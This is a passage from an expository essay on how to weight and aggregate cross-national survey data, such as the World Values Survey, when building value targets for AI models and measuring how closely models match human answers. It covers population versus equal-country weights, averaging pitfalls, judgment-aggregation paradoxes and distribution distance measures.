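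The gap between the population-weighted and equal-country averages follows from a short formula, which has the same form as the one for non-response bias:

$$\bar{x}_{\text{population}} - \bar{x}_{\text{equal}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(N, x)}{\bar{N}}$$

$N$ is a country's population, $\bar{N}$ is the average population, and $x$ is the percentage who agree. In the example the covariance is −13,900 and the average population is 570 million, so the gap is −24.4 points. If agreement were unrelated to size, the covariance would be zero and both schemes would give the same average, however large A was. Zieliński makes the same point about life satisfaction in *Weighting data in cross-national perspective*, where population weights matter most if people in big countries are more satisfied than people in small ones.

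### What population weights cost in precision

Population weighting makes very uneven use of the interviews. Each respondent in A stands for 1.4 million people, each in B for 120,000 and each in C for about 8,300. Most of the result therefore rests on 1,000 of the 4,700 interviews. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple measure of the loss, which Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, call the most common formula for this purpose. It converts a weighted sample into the number of equally weighted respondents who would give the same precision:

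$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \text{CV}^2(w)} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of respondent $i$, and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. With equal weights, CV is zero and the effective sample is as large as the actual one. In the example, population weights reduce the effective sample from 4,700 to about 1,465, while equal-country weights reduce it to about 4,030.

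The loss of precision from population weighting is a weak reason to prefer equal-country weights. It widens the 95% margin of error around the population-weighted figure from about 1.4 points either way to about 2.5, while the choice of weights moved the figure itself by more than 24 points.

Kish's formula can also mislead. It assumes that opinions vary equally within every group, and Zipf and Valliant warn that it isn't always relevant where researchers deliberately sample groups at different rates. In their sample of mental health organisations, the formula implied that unequal weights had multiplied the variance by more than six. A formula that accounted for the link between an organisation's size and its spending put the variance below that of a simple random sample. For the three countries, adding up the sampling errors directly gives a margin of 2.3 points, so using Kish's formula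 makes little difference.

Interviewing in proportion to population would avoid the loss, but it would put about 3,848 of the 4,700 interviews in A and only 27 in C, which is too few to describe a country. Samples of similar size make sense for surveys whose main purpose is to compare countries. Combining the samples to represent humanity as a whole is a secondary use, and it requires weights.

Weights also determine how much a fault in one country's sample changes the combined result. If A's respondents overstate their agreement by five points, because some of them fear the authorities, the combined figure rises by 4.1 points under population weighting and by 1.7 under equal-country weighting. Under population weighting, the result therefore depends mostly on fieldwork in a few very large countries. In the population weights for the Global Flourishing Study, an international survey of well-being,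 India counts for 39.6% and Hong Kong for 0.3%, according to *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses*. A WVS target with similar weights would depend heavily on an Indian sample interviewed only in Hindi.

### Real questions move less

The imaginary countries were chosen so that agreement falls steeply as population rises. Real questions are often less sensitive to weighting. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, a question Durmus and colleagues also put to their model, 48.67% of respondents in Türkiye chose the economy, against 41.2% in the United States and 83.08% in Russia. Counting the three countries equally gives an average of 57.7%. Weighting them by the United Nations' 2022 population estimates, about 338 million for the United States, 145 million for Russia and 85 million for Türkiye, gives 53.0%. The countries differ by up to 42 percentage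 points, but the average moves by less than five and a majority still chooses the economy. The largest country has the lowest figure and the second largest has the highest, so they partly offset each other.

The choice of countries matters more for this question than the choice of weights. Without Russia, the equal-country average drops to 44.9% and democracy wins. Leaving a country out gives it a weight of zero, and survey organisations often leave countries out for reasons unrelated to how much each should count, such as a government refusing to let interviewers in.

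The model's figure of 1.35% is far from the average under any weighting of these three countries. A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest components, which here are 41.2% and 83.08%. Checking this range takes a minute and shows whether a claim of misalignment depends on the weights.

Ana's claim of alignment depends on the weights. She got 63.6% for freedom by counting the United States, Türkiye and Nigeria equally. Pooling the respondents would have given 62.5%. Weighting by population gives 70.4%, which raises the model's error from 0.4 points under equal weighting to 6.4.

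The effect of weighting on a question about AI itself falls between these cases. Flanders and Nungsari used the survey's ordinary respondent weights and reported that 57.4% of people with an opinion judged AI good for humanity. Their averages for three groups of countries imply about 60% if all 24 countries count equally.

The weighting had a larger effect on the sorting of respondents into eleven groups with similar values. Repeating the sorting with exactly 1,000 people per country produced noticeably different groups. Their agreement with the original groups was about 0.43, where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. So the weights can change which groups appear to exist, and this matters for methods that seek agreement between groups.

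### The weights that come with the data

Survey files come with ready-made weights, and the choice among them can determine whom the target represents. World Values Survey (WVS) files contain two variables for combining countries. One of them, S018, applies equal-country weighting by making every national sample count as 1,000 people. The European Values Study's *EVS Trend File 1981-2017* (2022) gives the formula as 1,000 divided by the sample size, so each of the 1,200 respondents in the WVS file for the Philippines has a weight of 0.8333.

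The population weight in the World Values Survey, PWGHT, is 18,730 for each of the 1,000 respondents in Chile and about 43,908 for each of the 1,003 in Argentina. These weights add up to 18.7 and 44.0 million, roughly the countries' whole populations. The survey interviews only adults, so each respondent also represents some children.

Another weighting decision is whether to count children. About half of Nigerians are under 18, so Nigeria has about a third of the combined population of the three countries in the freedom question but only about a quarter of the adults. Weighting by total population assumes that adults can speak for their country's children, which is more plausible for a question about schools than for one about obedience to parents. The European Social Survey instead calculates its weights from the population aged 15 and over, divided by the sample size.

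Each country's sample still needs its own corrections, however countries and people are weighted. Zieliński multiplies the population weight by the post-stratification weight and a weight for unequal chances of selection. He also shows that the corrections can differ greatly between countries. In one survey from 1991, the American weights corrected for household size, region, gender and age, the Polish weights only for household size, and the Hungarian weights for gender and employment. AI researchers sometimes skip this step. The formulas that Durmus and colleagues and Jian and colleagues give for a group's response distribution count respondents without weighting them.

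The organisations that run the surveys disagree about when to weight countries by population. The European Values Study says users must apply population weights whenever they analyse countries together, to avoid over-representing small ones. Lynn and Anghelescu (2018), in *European Social Survey Round 8 Weighting Strategy*, recommend population weights for estimates covering several countries as a region, but not for comparing one country with another. In that round Iceland had 880 respondents for 0.3 million people, and Russia had 2,430 for 121 million, so with population weights each Russian respondent counts roughly 150 times as much as each Icelandic one. *Interviewer instructions*, part of the documentation for a file of 67 combined surveys, justifies such weights on the grounds that the Nordic and Baltic samples would otherwise outweigh those from India, China, the United States and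 Russia.

Programmes in other regions start from the opposite rule, giving each country equal weight. Afrobarometer (2020) weights African countries equally when it reports averages for the continent, and Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting* describes a variable that treats all national samples as equal in size. The AmericasBarometer scales every national survey to 1,500 respondents. In the OECD's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2015* (2019), an international study of school pupils, the equivalent variable is called "Senate Weight", after the US Senate, where every state has two votes regardless of population.

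Pew reports medians across countries. For example, Pew Charitable Trusts' *global trends* quotes a median of 54% across 36 countries who call economic inequality a very big problem. A median also counts countries equally, and one extreme country can't move it far. But it is awkward as a value target because the medians for different answers needn't add up to 100%. If three countries split 60–30–10, 10–60–30 and 30–10–60 over three options, the median for each option is 30%, so the medians add up to only 90%.

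### Should persons or cultures count equally?

The case for population weighting is that people, rather than countries, hold values, so a target that claims to describe what humans value should count each person once, regardless of nationality. Under equal-country weighting, Andorra, with about 80,000 inhabitants, has as much influence as China. One Andorran therefore counts for nearly 18,000 Chinese people, which is hard to justify.

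Equal-country weighting also depends on where borders are. When Czechoslovakia split at the end of 1992, its people's combined weight doubled, although their values had not changed. The same problem arises in survey files, which list some territories separately. Northern Ireland would have counted as much as Indonesia if Jian and colleagues had not removed it and other sub-national regions from their data.

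Those who prefer to count cultures equally worry that population weighting turns a target for humanity into a target for a few giant countries and erases the values of small peoples. They can also argue that a way of life tested over centuries contains knowledge about how to live, and that this knowledge doesn't become a hundred times more reliable when a hundred times more people share it. The judgments of people in one country aren't independent, because they went to similar schools and follow the same news.

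A formula that Zipf and Valliant give for samples drawn in clusters can make this argument precise. If any two people in a group of $N$ have opinions correlated at $\rho$, the group provides as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1 + \rho(N-1)}$$

independent people. For large groups this approaches $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.1, a country of 10 million and a country of 1,400 million are each worth about ten independent opinions, and they deserve practically equal weight.

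The disagreement is therefore about what survey answers represent. If they are evidence about what is good, correlated answers add little, so countries should get roughly equal weight. If they are claims people make about how a powerful technology should treat them, correlation is irrelevant, because each person's claim counts even when many people want the same thing for the same reason. Survey questions fit the second reading better, since most ask what matters to respondents or what they would accept.

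Countries are only rough stand-ins for cultures, though they do capture real differences in values. When Jian and colleagues compared groups of WVS respondents who differed in just one characteristic, the answers differed far more when that characteristic was country than when it was gender, age, education or income. The average difference was 0.478 for country and between 0.214 and 0.288 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. But equal-country weighting relies on the borders that history produced. It gives Sweden, Norway and Denmark a vote each even though their cultures are related, while the many cultures within India or Nigeria share one vote. Someone who wants to count cultures equally would have to define them first.

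### Compromises and other constituencies

Compromises between the two positions make a country's weight proportional to $N^\alpha$, where an exponent of 0 gives equal-country weighting and an exponent of 1 gives population weighting. The best-known value in between is one half, the square-root rule that the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 for votes in a world assembly. On the newspaper question, this rule gives A 64.6% of the weight, B 29.9% and C 5.5%, and agreement is 42.3%. A majority agrees only if the exponent is below about 0.23, which is fairly close to equal-country weighting.

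Penrose chose the square root to give citizens of every country the same influence. His argument assumes that each citizen votes yes or no as if by tossing a coin, and that each country's delegate then casts all their votes for the winning side. The chance that one citizen's vote decides the national result is then about $\sqrt{2/(\pi N)}$, where $N$ is the population. That is 1 in 4,000 in a country of 10 million and 1 in 47,000 in a country of 1.4 billion. The larger country has 140 times as many people, but each of its citizens is about twelve times less likely to decide the result, so its delegate needs about twelve times as many votes.

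This reasoning doesn't carry over to the mixture formula, which has no delegates. A country where 30% of people are in favour contributes both that 30% and the other 70%, and each person's influence on the result is their country's weight divided by its population. Only population weighting makes that influence equal for everyone. Penrose's rule would suit a target that first reduced each country to its majority answer. For mixtures, it is a reasonable compromise between giving people equal weight and giving cultures equal weight, but his proof doesn't support it.

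The Council of the European Union uses a different compromise. Poland campaigned for square-root votes in 2007 and lost, and most decisions now need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. A similar double test for value targets would accept an answer only if it won both the count of countries and the count of people. In the three-country example, agreement wins in two countries but has the support of only 35.6% of people, so neither side passes. Reporting that neither side passes may be the most honest option, but a developer still has to decide what the model should do.

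A company might prefer to weight countries by their number of users, reasoning that a product should suit the people who use it. Suppose 20% of people in A, 50% in B and 60% in C use the model, and that users think like their compatriots. The target is then 41.1% agreement. The assumption that users think like their compatriots is doubtful, since early users of a technology tend to be younger, richer and better educated. A model tuned to its current users will also attract more people like them, who will then make up a larger part of the next target. Weighting by users also leaves out anyone too poor to be online, even if an official uses the model to help decide their loan or asylum application.

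The last example suggests weighting people by how much the model's behaviour affects them, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. This fits some questions very well. For example, there is a strong case for giving women's answers more weight than men's on whether a husband may beat his wife. But the weights would have to change from one question to the next, and deciding who is affected by a model's attitude to divorce or blasphemy is itself a moral judgment that a survey can't provide. Children and future generations may also be affected, but they can't answer the survey.

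Population weighting is the scheme that fits a target presented as the values of humanity. An equal-country figure is still worth reporting beside it, if it is labelled "the average country", to show how much the result depends on a few very populous countries. Pooled weighting has no comparable defence, because it gives a country more weight if its survey team could afford to interview more people, which has no bearing on moral authority.

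### Questions have weights too

An alignment score usually averages over many questions, which also need weights. Most researchers weight every question equally without discussing the choice. A topic's influence then depends on how many questions the survey's designers wrote about it.

Jian and colleagues scored models on 160 WVS questions in eleven topics. Of the questions, 42 cover social values, norms and stereotypes, 31 cover trust and membership of organisations, five cover security, and four cover religious values. When every question counts equally, the two largest topics make up 46% of the score and religious values 2.5%. If a model scores 0.9 on each of the 42 social questions and 0.5 on each of the four religious ones, its average over these 46 questions is 0.87. Averaging within each topic first, and then across the two topics, gives 0.70.

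Jian and colleagues used this second method, so each topic counted for one eleventh, and then checked the results with every question weighted equally. The ranking of the nine models by average accuracy stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. The ranking by how evenly a model's accuracy was spread across countries changed much more, with a correlation of 0.57. The paper describes its main conclusions as stable, which is true for accuracy, but anyone choosing the model that treats countries most evenly could pick a different one depending on how the questions are weighted.

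The same study also implicitly weights people within each country. Its score for a country is a plain average over 34 to 47 demographic groups, such as women aged 18 to 24. A group qualifies if it has more than ten respondents, so a group of eleven people can count as much as a group of several hundred.

Datasets that combine surveys have a similar imbalance between sources. Of the 2,556 questions that Durmus and colleagues collected, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the WVS. A plain average over the questions therefore gives Pew 86% of the weight, and Pew's researchers choose questions that will interest readers of opinion polls, without trying to cover human values evenly.

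Counting topics equally is better than counting questions equally when a few topics dominate, but it has the same weakness as counting countries equally, because the weights depend on where someone drew the boundaries. Splitting a topic in two doubles its weight. A topic can also lose all its weight if its questions are dropped. Jian and colleagues began with 257 questions in thirteen topics and kept only those that interviewers had asked in all 59 countries. The topic on perceptions of science and technology had no such question, so it did not count toward the score.

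## What is lost when answers are averaged?

Weights determine how much each person's answer counts. The result is a response distribution, with a percentage for every option. Analysts who want to rank countries or score models usually reduce this distribution to one number, which can be the same for two very different populations.

### Mean, median and most common answer

Most survey scales are *ordinal*, meaning the options have an order but no known distances between them. "Strongly agree" expresses more agreement than "agree", but nobody can say how much more. To get a mean, analysts number the options anyway and average the numbers. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, and the mode is the most common answer.

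Suppose people in two imaginary countries, D and E, rate the statement "Divorce should be easy to get" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country D | 42% | 10% | 0% | 8% | 40% | 2.94 | 2 | 1 |
| Country E | 5% | 22% | 50% | 20% | 3% | 2.94 | 3 | 3 |

D and E have the same mean, although D is sharply divided and half of E takes no side. The option closest to that mean is 3, "neither agree nor disagree", the only one that nobody in D chose.

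Each summary is the best single stand-in for a population under a different definition of error. If $x_i$ is person $i$'s answer and $c$ is the stand-in, then

$$\text{mean minimises}\ \sum_i (x_i-c)^2,\qquad \text{median minimises}\ \sum_i |x_i-c|,\qquad \text{mode minimises}\ \sum_i \mathbf{1}[x_i\neq c]$$

The last expression counts the people whose answer differs from $c$. Squaring gives large distances much more weight, so the mean falls in D's empty middle, where no one is more than about two steps away. The median minimizes the total distance to everyone's answers, which makes it a candidate for a compromise, but in a divided country a small shift in opinion can change it sharply. If 3% of D's people moved from 2 to 4, the median would jump from 2 to 4. The mode differs from the answers of 58% of D's people, and if 2% of the population switched from 1 to 5, the mode would also move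 from 1 to 5.

The mean also depends on how the analyst numbers the options. Suppose the analyst scores "strongly agree" as 7, because committed supporters seem to care much more than mild ones. D's mean rises to 3.74 and E's only to 3.00, so D looks clearly more supportive of easy divorce. D's median and mode don't change. Reporting the standard deviation beside the mean (1.86 for D and 0.86 for E on the original scale) is an easy improvement, but it doesn't show which answers the two camps chose.

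### How much of the disagreement is inside countries?

Country D is an extreme case. To find out how much national averages usually hide, researchers split the total variance of people's answers into two parts:

$$\text{Total variance} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{between countries}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,\sigma_g^2}_{\text{within countries}}$$

Here $w_g$ is the weight of country $g$, $\bar{x}_g$ is its mean, $\bar{x}$ is the overall mean and $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of answers inside the country. If two countries of equal weight have means of 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale and a standard deviation of 2 each, the variance between them is 1 and the variance within them is 4, so 20% of the total variance lies between countries. If the answers in each country follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower-scoring country will outscore a random person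 from the higher-scoring one about 24% of the time.

That imaginary 20% is close to a widely cited estimate. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies based on the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist who described national cultures by traits such as individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. It found that 16% to 21% of the variance lay between countries and the rest lay within them. The paper also quotes earlier estimates of the share between countries: 10% to 30% from one meta-analysis, 1% to 7% from a reanalysis of Hofstede's own data, and 4.2% from Hofstede himself.

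Much of the gap probably arises because the analyses use different units. In the 558 studies, each data point is the average of a whole sample, such as a group of Turkish bank employees. Averaging removes the disagreements among those employees, which understates the variation within countries and overstates the share of variation between them. Hofstede's 4.2% is based on single answers from individuals. This understates the share between countries, because carelessness and misreadings count as variation within a country. If half of the within-country variance in the example above were such noise, the real share between countries would be a third instead of a fifth.

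Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three data sets with different questionnaires: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples in 19 European countries, and WVS samples in 62 countries. All three showed more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high ratings to values related to autonomy, relationships and competence. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that only conformity values looked like good candidates for values shared within a national culture. They also tested and ruled out response styles as an explanation for the pattern.

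*A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) measured overlap instead of variance. It compared groups on 22 variables, such as moral attitudes, values and trust, and calculated what percentage of their answers overlapped. British and Polish participants' answers overlapped by about 86%, according to an account of the research in Science Trends. The average across all the paper's comparisons was 93%. Comparisons of men with women and of old with young raised that average, because countries were the least similar groups.

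Overlap makes two countries' answers look more similar than a correlation or a difference in means would. For two bell curves of equal width, an overlap of 86% means that about 3% of the variance lies between the countries. When 20% lies between them, the overlap is still 62%. Two countries can therefore overlap heavily and still differ in ways that matter politically, so anyone quoting one of these figures should say which measure it is.

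The estimates also depend on how abstract the questions are. Almost everyone values helpfulness, but people disagree more about what it requires. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom which behaviours particular values brought to mind, and found several meaningful differences between the countries. A chatbot given only people's ratings of helpfulness could easily offer advice that suits one of these countries and puzzles people in the others.

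Nationality still matters despite these results. In Jian and colleagues' comparison, it divided WVS respondents more than gender, age, education or income did. But a characteristic can divide people more than others do and still leave four fifths of their differences unexplained.

One way to keep some of this variety is to describe a country by the kinds of people who live there. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts about 95,000 WVS respondents into five types. The largest type, with 37.1% of respondents, scores high on stimulation and self-direction. Another, with 14.4%, scores high on power and has almost no interest in stimulation. All five types occur across countries in different proportions. A table of those proportions is hardly longer than a table of averages, and each type in it at least roughly describes real people.

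### From countries back to people

Taras and colleagues warn against treating a national average as if it described an individual, an error that social scientists call the *ecological fallacy*. A subtler form of the error is to assume that a relation between countries also holds between people. Here are three more imaginary countries, each split into a poorer and a richer half, with average income and the importance of God in people's lives on a ten-point scale.

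| | Poorer half | Richer half | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country F | $5,000, God 8 | $15,000, God 9 | $10,000, God 8.5 |
| Country G | $20,000, God 5 | $40,000, God 6 | $30,000, God 5.5 |
| Country H | $40,000, God 2 | $80,000, God 3 | $60,000, God 2.5 |

The richer the country, the less religious it is on average, but within each country the richer half is more religious. An assistant that had learnt from the last column that richer people are less religious would wrongly guess, in all three countries, that the richer of two neighbours prays less. The averages are correct, but they reflect everything else that distinguishes rich countries from poor ones, such as their schools and history, none of which differs between neighbours.

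Taras and colleagues come close to the fallacy themselves. They suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may resemble those of a lawyer in Shanghai more than those of a construction worker a few blocks away. That may well be true, but their data are sample averages, which can't show how alike two individuals are. Welzel and Inglehart base the defence of their index on the correlation between emancipative values and democracy. That correlation is also between countries, so it doesn't show whether an Egyptian with such values wants more democracy than one without them.

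### GPT models among the country averages

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, the best-known picture of the world's values, plots each country's average as a single point on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, gender equality and environmental protection. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values.

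In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues rebuilt the map from surveys carried out between 2005 and 2022. The map uses ten questions and indices on subjects such as happiness, trust, God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the weighted combinations of answers that capture the most variation between people. The first two combinations become the axes, and every respondent gets a position on each. The researchers then averaged the positions within each country and survey year, and averaged the years for each country, which reduced 393,536 responses to 107 points.

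The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in the answers, and the rest is lost before they are averaged by country. Averaging then removes all differences between people in the same country. A country where everyone is in the middle of the map gets the same point as one where people are split equally between opposite corners.

Tao and colleagues gave the ten questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and plotted the answers on the map. All five landed closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. But the researchers told the models to answer as "an average human being" or a close variant, such as "a world citizen", so the experiment measured the models' picture of a typical human. GPT-4o gave that person values close to Finland's, which is a factual mistake about the world's population, regardless of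 how the model would advise a user.

The researchers also asked the models to answer as an average person born and living in a named country. This reduced the mean distance between GPT-4o's answers and the countries' averages from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. GPT-4o's default answers were therefore much closer to the Finnish average than the answers it gave when asked to imitate a Finn, so a model's position on the map is poor evidence of how well it can predict the answers of people in nearby countries.

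*Which Humans?*, by Atari, Xue and colleagues, used many more questions. It compared GPT's answers on 262 WVS variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, sampling 1,000 responses from the model for each question. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The researchers also correlated each nation's average answers with the model's to measure their similarity. Across the 49 nations with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between this similarity and that distance was −0.70, so the model's answers generally became less similar as cultural distance grew.

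Atari and colleagues call this a bias towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. Their data support the pattern better than any particular explanation of it. Similarity to GPT correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with national income per person and with the United Nations' index of human development. Countries that are culturally close to the United States also tend to be rich and well schooled, so it is hard to tell from national averages which of these matters. The researchers think the training text is the most likely cause, since people in WEIRD societies wrote much of it, but they did not test this by varying the text.

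Both studies are good evidence against calling a model "human-like" without saying which humans. They show which national averages a model's answers resemble, the first on two broad axes and the second across a whole questionnaire, so they can't show that GPT's answers are closer to a given American's than to a given Ethiopian's. For example, a surgeon in Addis Ababa may well give answers closer to GPT's than a farmhand in Alabama would.

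Reducing a model to a single point also hides the variation in its answers. Zhang and colleagues ran 150,000 queries on each of their models and measured how widely its answers spread. In 11 of the 21 models they report in detail, the spread was smaller than in any national group of WVS respondents. A model whose average answer exactly matches a country's could still lack nearly all of the variety in that country's answers.

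### Comparing a model with one person at a time

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by comparing the model with each respondent first and averaging afterwards. As with Ana and Bola, the order changes the result. A model that always answers 3 on the divorce question is only 0.06 steps from the mean in both D and E, but its average distance from individual respondents is 1.82 steps in D and 0.58 in E.

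Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, followed this second procedure with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries. They asked each model every question 20 times and took its most frequent answer. For each question, a respondent's alignment score with a model is

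$$1-\frac{|\text{respondent's answer}-\text{model's answer}|}{\text{number of options}}$$

On a five-point scale, identical answers score 1 and answers at opposite ends score 0.2. Because every respondent has a score, the researchers could group the same people by country, schooling, income or religion.

| Groups compared | Difference in average alignment score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
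| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| Households most and least comfortable with their income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

In each row, the first group was closer to the models. People with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs also scored higher. Atari and colleagues found a bias between nations, and these results show a similar one within Europe, between classes as well as countries.

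To test whether Swedes score higher just because more of them are graduates with comfortable incomes, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each national sample to resemble the whole survey in age, education, income, occupation and other characteristics. The differences between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variance in people's alignment scores, depending on the AI model, which was roughly as much as all 15 social characteristics together, or more. Country and social characteristics combined explained the most, from 27.8% for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Even then, more than half of the variation was between people who shared the same country, class, religion and other recorded characteristics.

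Country mattered less for most models when the researchers used only 21 questions about abstract values, such as how much respondents resemble someone who values tradition. The full set adds opinions on subjects like climate change, the European Union and income inequality, where national politics and media probably have more influence. So researchers may disagree about how much nationality matters because they ask about different things. Some of the most contested opinions are missing because the analysis left out eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions.

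The scoring formula has the weakness of rewarding models for answering near the middle of the scale on any question where respondents do. Apart from the subtraction, it averages absolute distances, and the median is the single answer that minimises them. The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.745 and Mistral Large at 0.708, are also the two identified in the paper as tending to answer at the midpoint. Wightman and colleagues found that people's preference for extreme answers did not account for the main gaps between groups. That finding supports comparing Swedes with Bulgarians more than it supports ranking the models.

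### A majority that contradicts itself

A value target covers many questions, and a builder who summarises the answers to each one separately can end up with a set of views that nobody holds. Suppose three people agree that the law should allow assisted dying if, and only if, two conditions are met: people have a right to decide about their own death, and the law can protect vulnerable patients from pressure.

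| | Is there such a right? | Can the law protect patients? | Should the law allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deniz | Yes | No | No |
| Emeka | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three sets of answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. Most respondents accept that the right exists, and most accept that the safeguards work. Everyone agrees that these two conditions would justify the law, yet most oppose it. A model trained on the majority answers would tell a user that both conditions hold and then oppose the law without being able to explain why.

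Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that, for questions connected in this way, no voting rule that meets three conditions always produces a complete and consistent set of answers. The conditions are that the rule accepts every possible combination of consistent individual views, gives every person the same influence, and decides each question by the same method, using only the answers to that question. Changing the majority threshold from half to two thirds, or to any other figure, therefore doesn't remove the problem.

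The builder can avoid this inconsistency, but each method has a drawback. If the builder takes a vote only on the two conditions and deduces the conclusion from the results, the model supports a law that two of the three people oppose. Voting only on the conclusion respects their verdict but gives the model no reasons for it that a majority supports. The builder can also adopt the complete views of one real respondent who is close to the others. Those views will be consistent if the respondent is, but this gives one person far more influence than anyone else.

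A target built from the World Values Survey will rarely contradict itself outright, because survey questions are seldom tightly linked, but it can still match nobody's views. Suppose one person answers yes, yes, no to three unrelated questions; a second answers yes, no, yes; and a third answers no, yes, yes. The majority answer to each question is yes, but none of the three people answered yes to all of them.

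### How answers go together

Keeping the full percentages for each question doesn't solve this either. In the assisted-dying example, the shares answering yes are two thirds, two thirds and one third. A model could reproduce all three figures by choosing each answer independently at random with those probabilities. But 48% of the imaginary people it produced would contradict themselves, and only 44% would hold the same combination of views as Carla, Deniz or Emeka.

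The percentages for single questions are *marginal* distributions. The *joint* distribution gives the share of people who hold each combination of answers, and many joint distributions fit the same marginal ones. For example, if half of a population want religion to play a stronger role in society and half think that mothers of young children should stay at home, the marginal distributions don't show how many people hold both views.

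| | Both | Only religion | Only mothers at home | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.6 |
| Model that answers independently | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Model that follows a stereotype | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

Both models would get a perfect score on each question. The first does not reflect the tendency of the two opinions to go together. The second leaves out the fifth of the population who hold one opinion without the other, such as devout mothers with careers.

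Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, looked for errors of this kind in four small open models. Each model answered 143 WVS questions within one conversation, and Libovický treated repeated conversations as separate respondents. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, once across a model's conversations and once across real people, and measured the distance between the two tables of correlations. This distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between the human populations of different countries, and from roughly 1.1 to 2.1 between models and humans.

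A version of Mistral that wrote out its reasoning first did best question by question. Its average answers were about as close to the American ones as those of another Western country would be. But its distance on the correlations was 1.62, because its answers were much more strongly correlated with each other than people's are, as in the last row of the table. A Llama model with the same instructions matched the American averages less well but the correlations better. Across all the setups, closer averages tended to go with a worse match on the correlations.

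These models had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems, so the exact distances may not carry over. Repeated conversations with one model are also an odd substitute for a population. Some extra consistency may be welcome in a single assistant, since few users want an adviser whose views on religion and family are as loosely connected as a country's. The results are more damaging for simulated surveys, where researchers often want to know which opinions go together. A campaign planner who used the Mistral model to find religious voters with liberal views on working mothers would find too few of them.

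## How is closeness to a human distribution measured?

Nearly all alignment scores compare a model's answers with people's one question at a time and then average over the questions. Researchers use several measures of distance for the comparison, and these can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Few studies check whether a model's opinions on different questions correlate the way people's do.

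### Three distances

*Total variation* is the share of answers that would have to move from one option to another for two distributions to match, as in the table on freedom and equality. If $P(i)$ is the share of people who choose option $i$ and $Q(i)$ is the model's probability for it, then

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P(i)-Q(i)|$$

The sum is halved because it counts every misplaced answer twice, once as a surplus and once as a shortage. The result ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

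*Jensen–Shannon divergence* is a repaired version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the training loss that Cao and colleagues used. KL becomes infinite as soon as a model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. The repair is to compare each distribution with $M$, the halfway mixture of the two:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

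With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen–Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon *distance*. The two are easy to mix up, and a divergence of 0.04 is a distance of 0.2, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which one they report and which logarithm base they used.

Both measures ignore the order of the options. Swapping "agree" with "strongly disagree" in both distributions would leave them unchanged. *Wasserstein distance* does respect the order, because it counts how many steps each answer has to move. *ChronoCulture* (2026) gives a formula based on cumulative shares, which for a scale of $K$ evenly spaced options becomes

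$$W(P,Q) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} |F_P(j)-F_Q(j)|$$

Here $F_P(j)$ is the share of people who chose option $j$ or a lower one, and $F_Q(j)$ is the same share for the model. The gap between them at $j$ is the share of answers that must cross the line between $j$ and $j+1$ to make the two distributions match. Dividing by $K-1$, the longest possible move, makes distances range from 0 to 1 whatever the length of the scale.

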